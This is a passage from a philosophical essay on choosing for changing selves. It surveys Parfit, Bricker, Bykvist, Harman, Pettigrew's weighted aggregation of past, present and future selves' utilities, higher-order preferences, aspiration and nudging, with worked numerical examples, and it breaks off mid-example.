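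The example may be less decisive than it looks. The young Parfit presumably wanted to be someone who cared about writing poems, and writing them reluctantly, out of duty, wouldn't give him that. The dying writer only has to post a parcel, and it seems more reasonable to ask him to do that for the sake of his earlier self, who wrote the book. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, also doubts Parfit's case, but he denies that Parfit's view implies that what happens to our projects after we die doesn't matter. That implication would be unwelcome, and dying does seem different from losing a desire, since people who die wanting something never stopped wanting it.

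Another way to defend past desires is to argue that satisfying them benefits a person in the past. According to *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, satisfying a desire that someone no longer has is good for them at the time they had it. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has argued the same. On this view, publishing the manuscript would make the writer's working years better than they would otherwise have been, even though he was indifferent at the end. Not everyone who thinks that welfare consists in satisfied desires agrees, and *Past Desires and Well-being* argues that such theorists have to deny that fulfilling lost desires contributes to welfare.

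Even if we can benefit our past selves, we may not have much reason to. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, unsure whether he had a ten-hour operation without anaesthetic yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. Like most people, he would much prefer to have already had the ten-hour operation. We seem to care far less about past suffering than about future suffering. But Parfit notes that this bias doesn't extend to events that make us proud or ashamed of our lives. If so, this bias gives the writer little reason to disregard his life's work.

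Bykvist (2003), in *The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences*, takes a position between Bricker's and Hare's. As Viganò describes it, a past preference about what happens now counts only if the person's present preferences sustain it. This correctly implies that Parfit needn't write poems, and it allows a thirty-year ambition to count for more than last week's whim, if the person still has both. But it also implies that the writer should leave his manuscript in the drawer, however long he was devoted to it. People who find that troubling will prefer Bricker's theory.

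### Judging a life by the preferences held in it

Bricker thinks that prudence should take a person's past, present and future preferences into account. It should also handle choices that change those preferences, as Aneri's does. His method is to imagine each life the person could lead, average the utility functions they would have at different times in that life, and use the result to score that same life. If life L lasts from time 1 to time n, its score is

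[u₁(L) + u₂(L) + … + u_n(L)] / n

The prudent life is the one with the highest score. Within each life, the scoring uses the same averaging that made it reasonable for Chinara to write her novel.

Bricker divides by n because a simple total would rank longer lives higher even when nobody wants the extra time. He considers a man with incurable cancer who has always thought, and always will, that a final year of mental and physical decline would be worthless. Suppose he always rates a life of 51 years that includes this year at 100, and a life of 50 years without it at 101. The totals are 51 × 100 = 5,100 and 50 × 101 = 5,050, so the longer life ranks higher, although he prefers the shorter one at every moment of either life. The averages are 100 and 101, so the shorter life ranks higher, as he prefers.

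Bricker then applies the theory to a philosopher whose only job offer is in rural Wyoming, and who would otherwise drive a taxi in New York. The philosopher hates the idea of country life, but if he moved he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies and be much more content than he would be driving a taxi. Bricker thinks he should go. To use invented figures, suppose the philosopher rates life in Wyoming at 2 for his first 30 years and at 9 for the 40 years after he moves. The average is (30 × 2 + 40 × 9) / 70 = 6. If he would rate life in New York at 5 throughout, Wyoming is better. If he had only ten years left, the average for Wyoming would be (30 × 2 + 10 × 9) / 40 = 3.75, which is below 5, so he should stay in New York. His early dislike of the country therefore counts in proportion to the number of years he has it.

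The theory ignores what the taxi driver would have thought of Wyoming for the rest of his life, because he never goes there. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, defends a similar idea: what matters is how people feel about a life while they are leading it. He applies it to the person who will prefer being single if married and being married if single. Again with invented figures:

| | Being married | Being single |
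|---|---|---|
| How they would feel if married | 4 | 9 |
| How they would feel if single | 8 | 6 |

They will envy the other life whichever they choose, but the 9 and the 8 measure feelings about lives they won't be leading. On Bykvist's view they should compare the 4 with the 6 and stay single. This is an attractive way to handle cases where people prefer whichever life they don't have, and it gives a definite answer, whereas under a rule like "do what you will later prefer" they would keep switching between the two options.

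These theories have more trouble with changes that a person finds abhorrent. Bricker imagines a pill that makes people completely satisfied with whatever happens to them. His theory seems to recommend it, since the satisfied life would score very well. He replies that such a sharp break in preferences would amount to death, so that the satisfaction would belong to someone else. But he also suspects that survival comes in degrees, and if he is right, the philosopher who learns to love rodeos has partly died as well. Dorsey avoids the problem by denying that it is as reasonable to change our desires to fit the world as to change the world to fit our desires. Bricker treats the two as equally good ways to be prudent, and the pill is a reason to doubt this. (The more general difficulty, that a change can produce its own approval, also affects theories that appeal to what people would endorse.)

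### Reasons that come from the future

A person who has no desire to visit the dentist may still think they have a reason to go, because otherwise they will have toothache next month. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel argued that reasons in general are timeless, so a reason someone will have later gives them a reason to act now. If they will be in Rome in six weeks and will have a reason to speak Italian there, they have a reason to start learning it now, whether or not they feel like it. Nagel thought that someone who recognises that they will have a reason later, but sees no connection with what to do now, fails to treat the present as just one time among others in their life.

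This is a serious problem for a present-aim theory that counts only the desires people happen to have. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit exaggerates how often we let future reasons guide us, but agrees that they sometimes have authority now. Parfit's critical version can allow for this, because it can include the claim that reason requires us to care about our future pain.

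Nagel recognised that his argument helps much less when values change. He thinks the young man who expects to become respectable could respond in two ways. The young man could treat his values like preferences for different ways of living, and follow the timeless principle that people should be able to live as they choose. He would then have a reason to keep a respectable career open. Or he could treat his present values as correct for all times. He would still be acting on timeless reasons, but his later enthusiasm for status would give him no reason to do anything. Both responses are compatible with the claim that reasons are timeless, so he can't use it to choose between them.

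The philosopher David Brink, whose view Viganò discusses, would have the young man follow whichever values are in fact more worthwhile. This favours no particular time, but as Brink admits, it may require people to act for reasons they don't yet accept. The young man already thinks he is following the better values, and the advice gives him no new way to check whether he is right.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

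People often appeal to the future more informally, by asking how they will feel about a decision afterwards. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. This reasoning seems sensible.

But suppose a fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby. She knows she would love the child and be glad she had it, so she concludes that she should have it. Harman thinks this is clearly bad reasoning, because being a mother and getting a good education would both be harder for the girl than if she waited. Her later gladness wouldn't be a mistake, though. She could admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably not wish that her child had never existed.

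To explain what has gone wrong, Harman considers the principle that if people expect to have a reasonable preference later, when they will be no worse informed and no worse at judging what matters, they should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible. If you know that tomorrow you will reasonably be 90 per cent sure of something, and you won't be thinking less clearly or missing any facts, you should arguably be 90 per cent sure of it today. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, but what it is reasonable to want also depends on whom we love, and that changes. The girl who is deciding does not yet have the child whom the mother loves.

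Pettigrew's example of Deborah is even clearer. She has decided to have a baby but has a virus. A child conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, while one conceived in three months would be at no extra risk. If she doesn't wait, she will most likely come to prefer the child she has to any other, including the healthy one she would have had by waiting. Treating that future preference as a reason not to wait would be perverse, because the attachment that will justify it doesn't exist yet, and she would become just as attached to the other child.

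This suggests a simpler diagnosis, that foreseen gladness is useless whenever a person will be glad whatever they do. Harman thinks this is true but incomplete, because when either choice will leave us glad, we often conclude that we can't go wrong, yet the fourteen-year-old can. Asking which choice would make a person gladder doesn't help either. Harman describes a mother of four who is only just coping, and who knows that a fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she didn't have the child, she would be mildly glad to have been sensible. If she did, she would be intensely glad, because she would love the child, even though having it was the worse decision.

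Harman's most controversial example is a deaf baby whose parents could choose a cochlear implant. If they decline it, they may later love an adult whose character was shaped by deafness, and reasonably not wish him different. She argues that they should still choose the implant, because he isn't yet that person when they decide. This assumes that being deaf is worse than hearing, which many deaf people would deny. Her argument about the fourteen-year-old doesn't depend on that assumption.

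Foreseen gladness can still be good evidence that an option is better. Harman's was, since she would be glad to have worked on her paper because working was the better option. Foreseen gladness is not good evidence when it would come from false information, from love for someone whom the choice brings into one's life, or from no longer being able to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

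The same problem affects what people can learn from parents. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses to the value of parenthood because they will be thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist. If the objection is right, we would expect most parents to say they would have children again, as most of the Polish parents surveyed did. The minority who said they wouldn't may be more informative, since they said so despite any such attachment.

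Foreseen regret can mislead people too. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is deciding whether to write a novel that meets her current literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are and she will wish she had. She will regret either choice, so she needs to look at the reasons for her regret. Regretting the novel is evidence about whether it is worth writing if her higher standards would let her see real faults in it, but very little evidence if she would merely have come to like a different sort of novel.

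Another of Harman's examples closely resembles Aneri's case. Someone who likes to challenge authority is thinking of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. They know the army would make them tougher and more respectful of authority, and that they would come to value these changes. Harman thinks that here too, expecting to be glad they joined doesn't justify joining, because a preference can be reasonable for the person they would become without being reasonable for them now. Similarly, if Aneri joins the police, she will probably be glad she did, but largely because the job will have taught her to value conformity more. Her gladness is therefore poor evidence that police work is better by her present values, on which it scores 3 and conservation scores 6. She could still give weight to what the police officer she would become would want, as she might to the wishes of a friend with different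 values, but she would have to decide how much.

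## Can the preferences of different times be combined into one utility function?

If Aneri decides to give some weight to the values of the police officer she might become, she needs a way to combine them with her own. Pettigrew proposes the Aggregate Utility Solution, which treats a person as a group made up of their past, present and possible future selves. On his view, the person should choose as such a group might, by taking an average of its members' utilities that gives some members more weight than others.

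### The rule

Aneri first lists the ways her life could go. Each description covers what happens to her and what she values at each time. She then takes a weighted average of how her selves in that life rate it. Finally, she multiplies each average by the probability of that life and adds up the results:

V(a) = sum over s of P(s) × [α₁u₁(s) + α₂u₂(s) + … + α_nu_n(s)]

Here a is the option, s is a way her life could go, and P(s) is how likely she thinks s is if she chooses a. She has the local utility functions u₁ to u_n at different times in s. The weights α₁ to α_n add up to 1 and can differ from one possible life to another.

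The formula averages Aneri's utilities from different times but uses only her present beliefs. Pettigrew explains the difference by imagining someone who decides on behalf of a group. The members all want the decision to rest on the truth, so they can't complain if it relies on the decider's best estimate of the facts, provided that estimate takes account of what they know. They could complain if the decision reflected only the decider's values. Similarly, Aneri's present beliefs should already reflect any evidence her past opinions provide.

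To apply the rule to the illustrative figures used earlier, let w be the weight on Aneri's present self and 1 − w the weight on the self she becomes. If she takes the conservation job, her values don't change and both selves rate it at 6. If she joins the police, her present self rates that life at 3 and her later self rates it at 7:

conservation: 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

police: 3w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 4w

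Police work scores higher than conservation work only if 7 − 4w is more than 6, so w must be below 1/4. With equal weights, police work scores 5, so Aneri should choose conservation. The calculation leaves out the 2 that she would give to conservation work as a police officer, because she would have those values only if she joined the police. Like Bricker and Bykvist, Pettigrew judges each life by the values the person would hold in it.

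Several of the earlier answers are special cases of this rule. Setting w to 1 counts only present preferences, and setting it to 0 counts only the later ones. Bricker's theory gives every moment of a life the same weight.

### Why average, and why utilities?

A simpler method would combine the selves' rankings, much as an election combines voters' rankings of the candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such method can satisfy three plausible conditions at once. First, if every self prefers one option to another, the combined ranking must place that option higher. Second, no single self may always get its way. Third, the combined ranking of any two options must depend only on how the selves rank those two.

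Pettigrew would be willing to give up the last condition. His main objection to using rankings is that they leave out how strongly each self prefers one option to another. He illustrates this with two groups of three voters, who could equally be three selves:

| | First member | Second member | Third member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, option A | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Group 1, option B | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
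| Group 2, option A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Group 2, option B | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

In both groups, the first and third members prefer A and the second prefers B. A method that uses only rankings must therefore treat the groups alike, although the second member of group 2 cares far more about the choice than the other two do.

This explains why we might use utilities, but not why we should average them. For that, Pettigrew relies on what he calls the principle of minimal mutilation, which says that a compromise shouldn't be further from the members' views than it needs to be. Suppose Aneri joins the police. At different times she will have two local utility functions, which we can write as (6, 3) and (2, 7), with conservation work first. Someone suggests (3, 3) as a compromise. Compare it with (4.5, 4.5), which is the weighted average when w is 5/8. If we plot the pairs as points on a graph and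 measure the distances in a straight line:

| | Distance from present self | Distance from later self |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 4.12 |
| (4.5, 4.5) | 2.12 | 3.54 |

The average is closer to both selves, so (3, 3) departs from their values more than necessary. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti first proved the general theorem that some alternative is closer to every member if and only if the compromise isn't a weighted average.

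The argument depends on measuring the distance between two sets of values in a straight line. Pettigrew defends this with five conditions that a measure of distance should meet. One is that adding an option on which two people agree shouldn't change the distance between their values. Another is that if two people rank a pair of options in the same order, swapping one person's ratings of the two options should increase the distance.

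The case for averaging is only as strong as the case for the condition about swapping, and that condition is less obvious than the others. Without it, we could measure distance by adding up the differences in the ratings. On that measure, (3, 3) and (4.5, 4.5) are both 3 from Aneri's present self and 5 from her later self. No compromise could be closer to both selves, because the selves are 8 apart.

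Pettigrew also points out that people who accept expected utility theory already use weighted averages. To find the expected utility of going out without an umbrella, they take the rating of someone who knows it will rain and the rating of someone who knows it won't, and average the two, weighting each by the probability of that weather. This makes averaging a natural choice for combining preferences from different times, though uncertainty about the weather is very different from a conflict of values.

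Even if the argument succeeds, it does not determine the weights. Someone who thinks that only present preferences count can accept every step, because (6, 3) is the weighted average when w is 1.

### How much detail?

Averaging utilities can also give different answers depending on how we describe the outcomes. Pettigrew takes this objection from the philosopher Matthias Hild and illustrates it with two friends, Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura would rate the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and she is 75 per cent sure that the film is the biography. Noni would rate them the other way round, and she is 75 per cent sure that it is the drama. Each therefore gives the film an expected utility of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1. Both rate staying at home at 0.

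If we treat "seeing *Washington*" as a single outcome, its average utility is 1, so they should go. But if we treat the two possible films as separate outcomes, the biography averages (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 and so does the drama, so they should stay at home. The single outcome has a positive average only because each friend expects the film the other would hate.

The same thing can happen between a younger and an older self who differ in their beliefs as well as their values. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail that adding more would not change how any past, present or possible future self rates them. Maura and Noni should therefore use the two separate outcomes and stay at home. This is sensible, since a person's values are usually a better guide than ratings that mix their values with someone's mistaken beliefs. But it is demanding, because people have to anticipate what every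 self they might become would care about, and they may not be able to do this when an experience is epistemically transformative.

### Putting two selves on the same scale

The calculation for Aneri assumes that her present self and her later self use the same scale. As the thermometer comparison showed, a utility function has no natural zero or unit. Halving the later self's figures would represent the same preferences, but the score for police work would become

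3w + 3.5(1 − w) = 3.5 − 0.5w

which is below 6 for every possible weight. Moving the zero has a similar effect. If we subtract 2 from each of the later self's figures, police work scores 3w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 2w, and conservation again always wins. According to Pettigrew, R. A. Briggs was the first to raise this problem for the selves of one person. Economists had long faced it when comparing different people.

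We can measure one self's utilities by looking at the risks that self would take. Suppose we give the best outcome a utility of 10 and the worst a utility of 0. If someone is indifferent between a third outcome for sure and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 7.5. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023) objects that people sometimes value the risk itself. Mountaineers wouldn't value a climb in the same way if it were perfectly safe, and Randell thinks that part of the value of becoming a teacher may lie in facing the risk of growing cynical and overcoming it. In such cases, the gambles people accept reflect how they value the risk as well as how much they want the outcomes.

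Pettigrew accepts that the method can go wrong, as a thermometer can, but thinks it usually works. Randell replies that transformative choices are unusual in just the way that makes the method unreliable. Even when it works, it measures each self separately. The figures of 10 and 0 were arbitrary, so we still need a way to match one self's scale with another's.

The economist John Harsanyi suggested an approach based on empathy. Aneri could ask whether she would rather be her present self in one situation or her future self in another. If she could rank all such combinations, and gambles on them, she would have a single scale for both selves. But she would have to imagine accurately what life is like for someone with quite different values, and the difficulty of doing that is often what makes these decisions hard.

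Another suggestion is the zero-one rule, which gives every self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. If the two jobs were the only outcomes, Aneri's present self would rate conservation at 1 and police work at 0, and the police officer would rate them the opposite way. A life in conservation would score 1, and a life in the police would score 0 × w + 1 × (1 − w) = 1 − w. Conservation would score higher whenever her present self had any weight at all, however much happier she would be in the police.

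Widening the range of outcomes creates a different problem. Pettigrew imagines a man named Michael who keeps thinking of more and more horrifying ways for a life to go. For example, suppose his best outcome is worth 10, his worst is worth −10 and a lemon ice cream is worth 5. Under the zero-one rule, the ice cream scores 15/20 = 0.75. If he then thinks of something worth −30, the ice cream's score rises to 35/40 = 0.875, but imagining a worse outcome shouldn't make him value ice cream more.

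We could instead look for two outcomes that Aneri values as much after the change as before, and use them to line up the scales, as we line up two thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water. Pettigrew adapts this idea from Jacob Ross's work on uncertainty between moral theories. Joining the police presumably won't affect how much Aneri likes chocolate or vanilla ice cream, but the outcomes in the calculation are whole lives, which also include a job. If she comes to like police work more, she will value every life that includes it more, whichever ice cream she eats.

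A life with chocolate may stay better than one with vanilla by the same amount. That would give the two scales the same unit but not the same zero, and Aneri needs both. If the same selves existed whichever job she took, moving one self's zero would add the same amount to each option and leave their ranking unchanged. But the police officer exists in only one of the two lives, so moving that officer's zero changes only one option's score.

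Pettigrew's own proposal, the matching intervals solution, is for Aneri to compare changes over time with differences at one time. Suppose that by her present values she rates traffic enforcement at −1 and running a nature reserve at 10. She then makes two judgments:

- After she joins, her liking for police work will rise by as much as she now prefers it to traffic enforcement, which is 3 − (−1) = 4. Her later rating will therefore be 3 + 4 = 7.
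- Her liking for conservation work will fall by as much as she now prefers running a reserve to it, which is 10 − 6 = 4. Her later rating will be 6 − 4 = 2.

These two figures fix the zero and the unit of her later scale. To use the method, she only needs to judge when two gaps are the same size, and doesn't need to know the absolute strength of any desire.

This is the best of the proposals, because people do say things like "I've come to love this job as much as I used to hate my last one". But their standards may have changed along with their values, as in the studies of seriously ill patients rating their quality of life. Aneri also has to make these judgments before she has been a police officer, so she will need to rely on people who have. Even a small error would change the values of w for which police work wins. If her later rating of it were 8 instead of 7, it would win for any w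 below 2/5, and if it were 6.5, only for any w below 1/7.

### Setting the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality requires very little of the weights, except that they add up to 1. But he suggests some considerations that people can reasonably take into account, based on Parfit's idea that we have reason to care more about the selves to whom we are more closely connected.

Weighting every moment equally may seem fairer. Suppose Aneri is 25, counts her values from age 18, and would have a police officer's values from now until she is 60. Her old values would cover 7 of the 42 years, so w would be 1/6. Police work would score 7 − 4/6, or about 6.33, and she should join.

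Pettigrew's main objection to equal weights is that they make it too attractive to adapt to whatever situation a person is in. Take someone who lives in an oppressive society, with one past, one present and one future self. They could work to make the society slightly better, which all three selves would rate at 4. Or they could learn to approve of the oppression. Their past and present selves would rate that life at 2, but their future self would rate it at 10. With equal weights:

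working for change: (4 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 4

learning to approve: (2 + 2 + 10) / 3 = 4.67

Equal weights therefore favour learning to approve, which Pettigrew finds monstrous. As with the Unchanging Utility Solution, he worries that people would abandon their present values too easily. He concludes that it is often reasonable to give more weight to the present self and to selves with similar values. If the person in this example gives the future self less than a quarter of the weight, working for change is the better choice.

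Pettigrew compares selves only by the values relevant to the decision. If Aneri's future self agreed with her about work but had strange views about impossible situations, those views shouldn't reduce the weight given to that self.

Closeness also helps with Fernando's pension. Suppose his present self has a weight of 0.8 and rates giving to charity at 6 and keeping the money for his children at 4. His older self has a weight of 0.2 and rates giving at 2. If the weights are fixed, keeping the money wins whenever his older self rates it above 10. It seems wrong that his older self could prevail just by wanting the money badly enough. On Pettigrew's view, the more extreme the older self's wishes are, the further they are from Fernando's present values and the less weight they get. If his older self rated keeping the money at 20 but had a weight of only 0.05, leaving 0.95 for his present self,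 giving would win by 5.8 to 4.8. This works only if the older self's weight falls quickly enough as his wishes grow stronger, and Pettigrew doesn't specify how quickly.

People are also connected to their other selves by shared memories, beliefs and experiences. They generally share less with selves further in the future, which gives them a reason to discount those selves' utilities. A past self's sacrifices can also be a reason to give its preferences weight. Pettigrew describes Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let her grandmother's wish that she go to university make the difference in her decision. Similarly, someone living on savings that their younger self gave up holidays to build might reasonably consider what that younger self wanted the money for.

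Even if Aneri accepts all of this, she still has to decide how much weight to give her future self. On the figures used here, she should join the police only if her future self gets more than three quarters of the weight. In one version of the case, Pettigrew rates police work at 2 by her present values and 18 by her later ones, and conservation at 6 by both. She should then join if her future self gets more than a quarter of the weight.

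### Paying to reverse a plan

Giving extra weight to the present self has an awkward consequence, because which self is present keeps changing. Suppose Aneri has joined the police and will eventually be assigned to one of two units. The flexible unit leaves some room for her own judgment, and the strict unit leaves almost none. At first she rates them at 6 and 3, and after five years she will rate them at 2 and 7. She always gives 80 per cent of the weight to her current self and 20 per cent to the other:

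| | Flexible unit | Strict unit |
|---|---|---|
| On joining | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.8 |
| Five years later | 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.2 |

The force plans to put her in the strict unit. When she joins, she pays £50 to change this to the flexible unit. Five years later, she pays another £50 to change it back. She ends up where she would have been if she had done nothing, but £100 poorer.

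The philosopher Arif Ahmed used the possibility of such losses to criticise Parfit's view that we may care less about future selves with whom we have weaker connections. As Pettigrew presents the argument, these connections weaken quickly at first and slowly later. An hour from now, you will have forgotten many details that you would still remember a minute from now. But you will remember almost as much of today in a year and an hour as in a year and a minute. A person who discounts the future at the rate these connections weaken will therefore tend to reverse their plans, like the woman who planned to wait for a reward in June and then took the smaller one in May. Ahmed argues that this leaves them open to exploitation, and that anyone who can be exploited in this way is irrational.

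Pettigrew accepts that his own theory allows such losses. Aneri could avoid them by fixing the weight of each self for life, but he thinks the only principled way to do this would be to give every self the same weight. That would bring back the problem of adapting too easily. It could also alienate her from her own decisions, because selves she has almost nothing in common with would count as much as her present self.

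He denies that being exploitable makes a person irrational. His example is someone who in the morning prefers to see *Hamilton*, in the afternoon prefers to see *In the Heights*, and would pay to change tickets each time. They lose money only if someone makes them both offers, and they may have no reason to expect this. Different preferences would not be better in every situation either. Preferring *In the Heights* all day would have saved them money, but if they could choose only once, in the morning, they would then have picked the show that was worse by their actual morning preferences.

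A defender of Ahmed could point out that we criticise people whose beliefs leave them open to sure losses. For example, someone who is 90 per cent sure that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40 per cent sure that Andi is under six feet will accept a pair of bets that is bound to lose money. Pettigrew agrees that these beliefs are irrational, but not merely because of the bets. We can prove that some other beliefs would serve this person better, on average across the bets they might face, however tall Andi is. The proof assumes that they value the winnings in the same way throughout. When values change, we have no single measure of success, so we can't use a similar proof to show that Aneri should have had different preferences.

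This seems a good reply to the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't tell Aneri how to avoid the loss. Like the holidaymaker with her deposit, she should either bind her later self or not pay in the first place. If she doesn't pay, she stays in the strict unit.

### Is a person like a group?

Pettigrew describes himself as a "corporate entity" made up of selves with different values. In her 2022 review of his book, Paul objected that this treats a person's future self as a third party. Aneri's calculation does use the police officer's ratings much as it could use a friend's. But unlike a friend, the officer is someone Aneri will be for decades if she joins. Giving the officer's ratings more weight could reflect this, but the weight alone doesn't explain why she should care about the officer's satisfaction as her own. Pettigrew answers that their shared memories, experiences and values give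 her a reason. This makes her concern weakest when the change is greatest, which is when people most need advice.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that the theory offers only limited practical guidance. Because the weights are almost unconstrained, it can recommend either of Fernando's options. She accepts that it can serve as a check, since a decision that no set of weights could justify deserves a second look, but most people struggling with a decision want more.

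Burri is also dissatisfied with closeness as a way to set the weights. In the published version of Pettigrew's example, the older Fernando will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri imagines Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction. She now wants to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits, but knows that when she retires she will want to give that money to charity. If closer values deserve more weight, she should commit to the portraits now. Burri thinks one could reasonably argue that her later values are morally better and so deserve more weight.

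Pettigrew's theory also allows Fernanda to give the better values more weight. But she would have to decide which of her values are better before she could calculate anything, and the averaging might then add little to her decision.

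## Should the changes a person would endorse decide?

Fernanda, the woman Burri imagined as Fernando's opposite, could give more weight to whichever of her values are morally better, but people who disagree about morality would also disagree about the weights. Another approach counts her later values if she would reach them through changes she herself endorses.

Aneri's answer may depend on when and how we ask her. Before joining the police, she might dislike the idea of valuing conformity more. Ten years later, she would probably be glad that she does. If she knew exactly what both careers were like, she might agree with either her earlier or her later self.

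### Approval beforehand

Most people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish they didn't. This wish is a higher-order preference, and the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin made such preferences central to their accounts of autonomy. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues call them meta-preferences in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), and give the example of people with racist or sexist instincts they would rather not have.

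Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in books, films, work and conversation. When his friends joke, he could join in and even enjoy it, but he thinks that would waste time. Yet he wishes he valued seriousness slightly less and frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does. He feels sure that spending more time with her would change him in this way. Under what Pettigrew calls the Utility of Utility Solution, Giang should follow this higher-order preference and see more of Gail.

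This is an attractive answer for Giang, and it could settle Aneri's choice too. If she wishes she found it easier to follow rules, joining the police would help her change in that way. If she dreads becoming more conformist, she should choose conservation.

But higher-order preferences often change along with the preferences they are about. Pettigrew imagines someone who prefers a child-free life and is glad to have that preference. After having a child, they prefer being a parent and are glad of that. They now have two sets of higher-order preferences to choose between, and appealing to a third level may only repeat the problem. People also have few levels of preference. Someone might wish for more refined tastes, and also wish they weren't snobbish enough to want them, but Pettigrew finds anything more elaborate far-fetched.

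Pettigrew also sees no reason why the higher-order preference should win. Giang could resolve his conflict by learning to value frivolity, or by no longer wishing that he did. Pettigrew compares Giang to someone who believes that the temperature is below 15 °C but denies that it is below 30 °C. Consistency requires this person to revise one of the two views, but doesn't determine which. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, raises the same doubt about a person who wants a co-worker to suffer and wants not to want this. Both are only desires, even if we may hope that the kinder one wins.

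Franklin and colleagues suggest that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. That seems right, because meta-preferences can come from bad sources too. A gay man whose family taught him to be ashamed may wish he had different desires, and it would be better for him to lose that wish.

### Working towards values one only partly grasps

Giang knows what he wants to value because he can see it in Gail. Many people start with a much vaguer idea. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who work to acquire values they don't yet fully understand. For example, a student may take a music class because she suspects that classical music is worth loving, though it bores her now. If she got a good grade but still found the music dull, she would feel that she had missed the point.

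Callard calls such a person's reasons "proleptic". They rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good", which the person hopes to replace with a better one. She distinguishes aspiration from cultivating a new desire to serve an old one, as when someone takes up golf to help their career. The golfer already understands what a career is worth to them, but the music student can't easily weigh music against her other aims because she doesn't yet know what music is worth.

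Paul finds a similar difficulty in the decision to have a child, but Callard answers it differently. Paul's chooser wants to discover what an experience is like, however it turns out, while Callard's aspirant wants a particular result and works towards it, often for years. Callard's account fits many prospective parents better, since they prepare for the role and try to become good at it before the child arrives.

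An aspirant's hunch can be wrong, though. Recruits to a religious sect may also feel that it offers something precious which they can't yet understand, and work hard to appreciate it. Callard explains how someone can rationally pursue a value before grasping it, but this doesn't show that the value is worth having. Her account is also little help to Fernando, whose values will change without any effort.

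### Approval afterwards

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein hold in *Nudge* (2008) that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". A nudge steers people towards an option without removing the others, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension plan that they are free to leave. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a satnav, which may offer a better route than the driver would find, but to a destination the driver has chosen.

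Many nudges pass this test easily. Sunstein describes Edna, who believes she should join her university's pension plan but never gets round to it, and is glad when the university enrols her automatically. Ted wishes he could give up smoking, and gruesome pictures on the packets finally make him stop. Both wanted the result beforehand and are pleased with it afterwards. Cases like Ted's may be common. When Sunstein asked roughly 200 people online whether they had any problem with self-control, 70 per cent said they did.

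Mary's case is harder because she will approve of whichever health plan is the default. She prefers the cheap, limited plan and has no interest in switching if she starts with it, but prefers the expensive, comprehensive one if that is the default. Her approval therefore can't show which is better. Sunstein accepts this, and suggests asking directly which plan would improve her welfare, or seeing what well-informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. He thinks the test still has some use, because it excludes plans that Mary would dislike once she had them. But he admits that it isn't entirely comforting if a nudge passes by altering people's preferences, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith comes to love Big Brother.

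The economist Robert Sugden thinks the test is less clear than this. In *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), he argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of it. In a passage quoted in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, he also says nudges should not be described as changing preferences. One of Sunstein's examples is Thomas, who is unsure about a risky operation and will be happy with whatever his doctor advises. A doctor who dwells on the benefits may change what Thomas is thinking about without changing what he cares about. In that case Thomas's approval is weak evidence, because a reminder of the risks might reverse it.

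Transformative experiences clearly change a person's values. Paul and Sunstein conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* (2025) that the test is indeterminate for such decisions, since people may be happy whichever way they choose. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), Pettigrew takes up an earlier version of their argument and describes a man who prefers to remain child-free until the government nudges him into adopting. He comes to love the child, prefers his new life and approves of the nudge. The nudge therefore passes the test, but only because it created the values by which he judges it. Pettigrew points out that relying on his approval repeats the mistake Harman found in "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning.

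An obvious repair is to require approval both before and after. Pettigrew thinks this isn't enough either, and gives these figures for a different person:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

Beforehand, this person would favour adopting by 128 to 120, and afterwards they would still favour it by 12 to 8. But if they didn't adopt, their values would stay as they are. By adopting, they would give up a life they would have gone on valuing at 120 for one they would value at only 12.

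Pettigrew's solution is to keep the requirement of approval at both times but to use decision-making utilities instead of local ones. Suppose the present self gets three quarters of the weight:

adopting: ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

not adopting: 120

The person wouldn't approve of the nudge beforehand, so it fails, as it should. Pettigrew then returns to the man who preferred to remain child-free. Before adopting, this man rates a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8. Afterwards, he would rate parenthood at 128. With the same weights:

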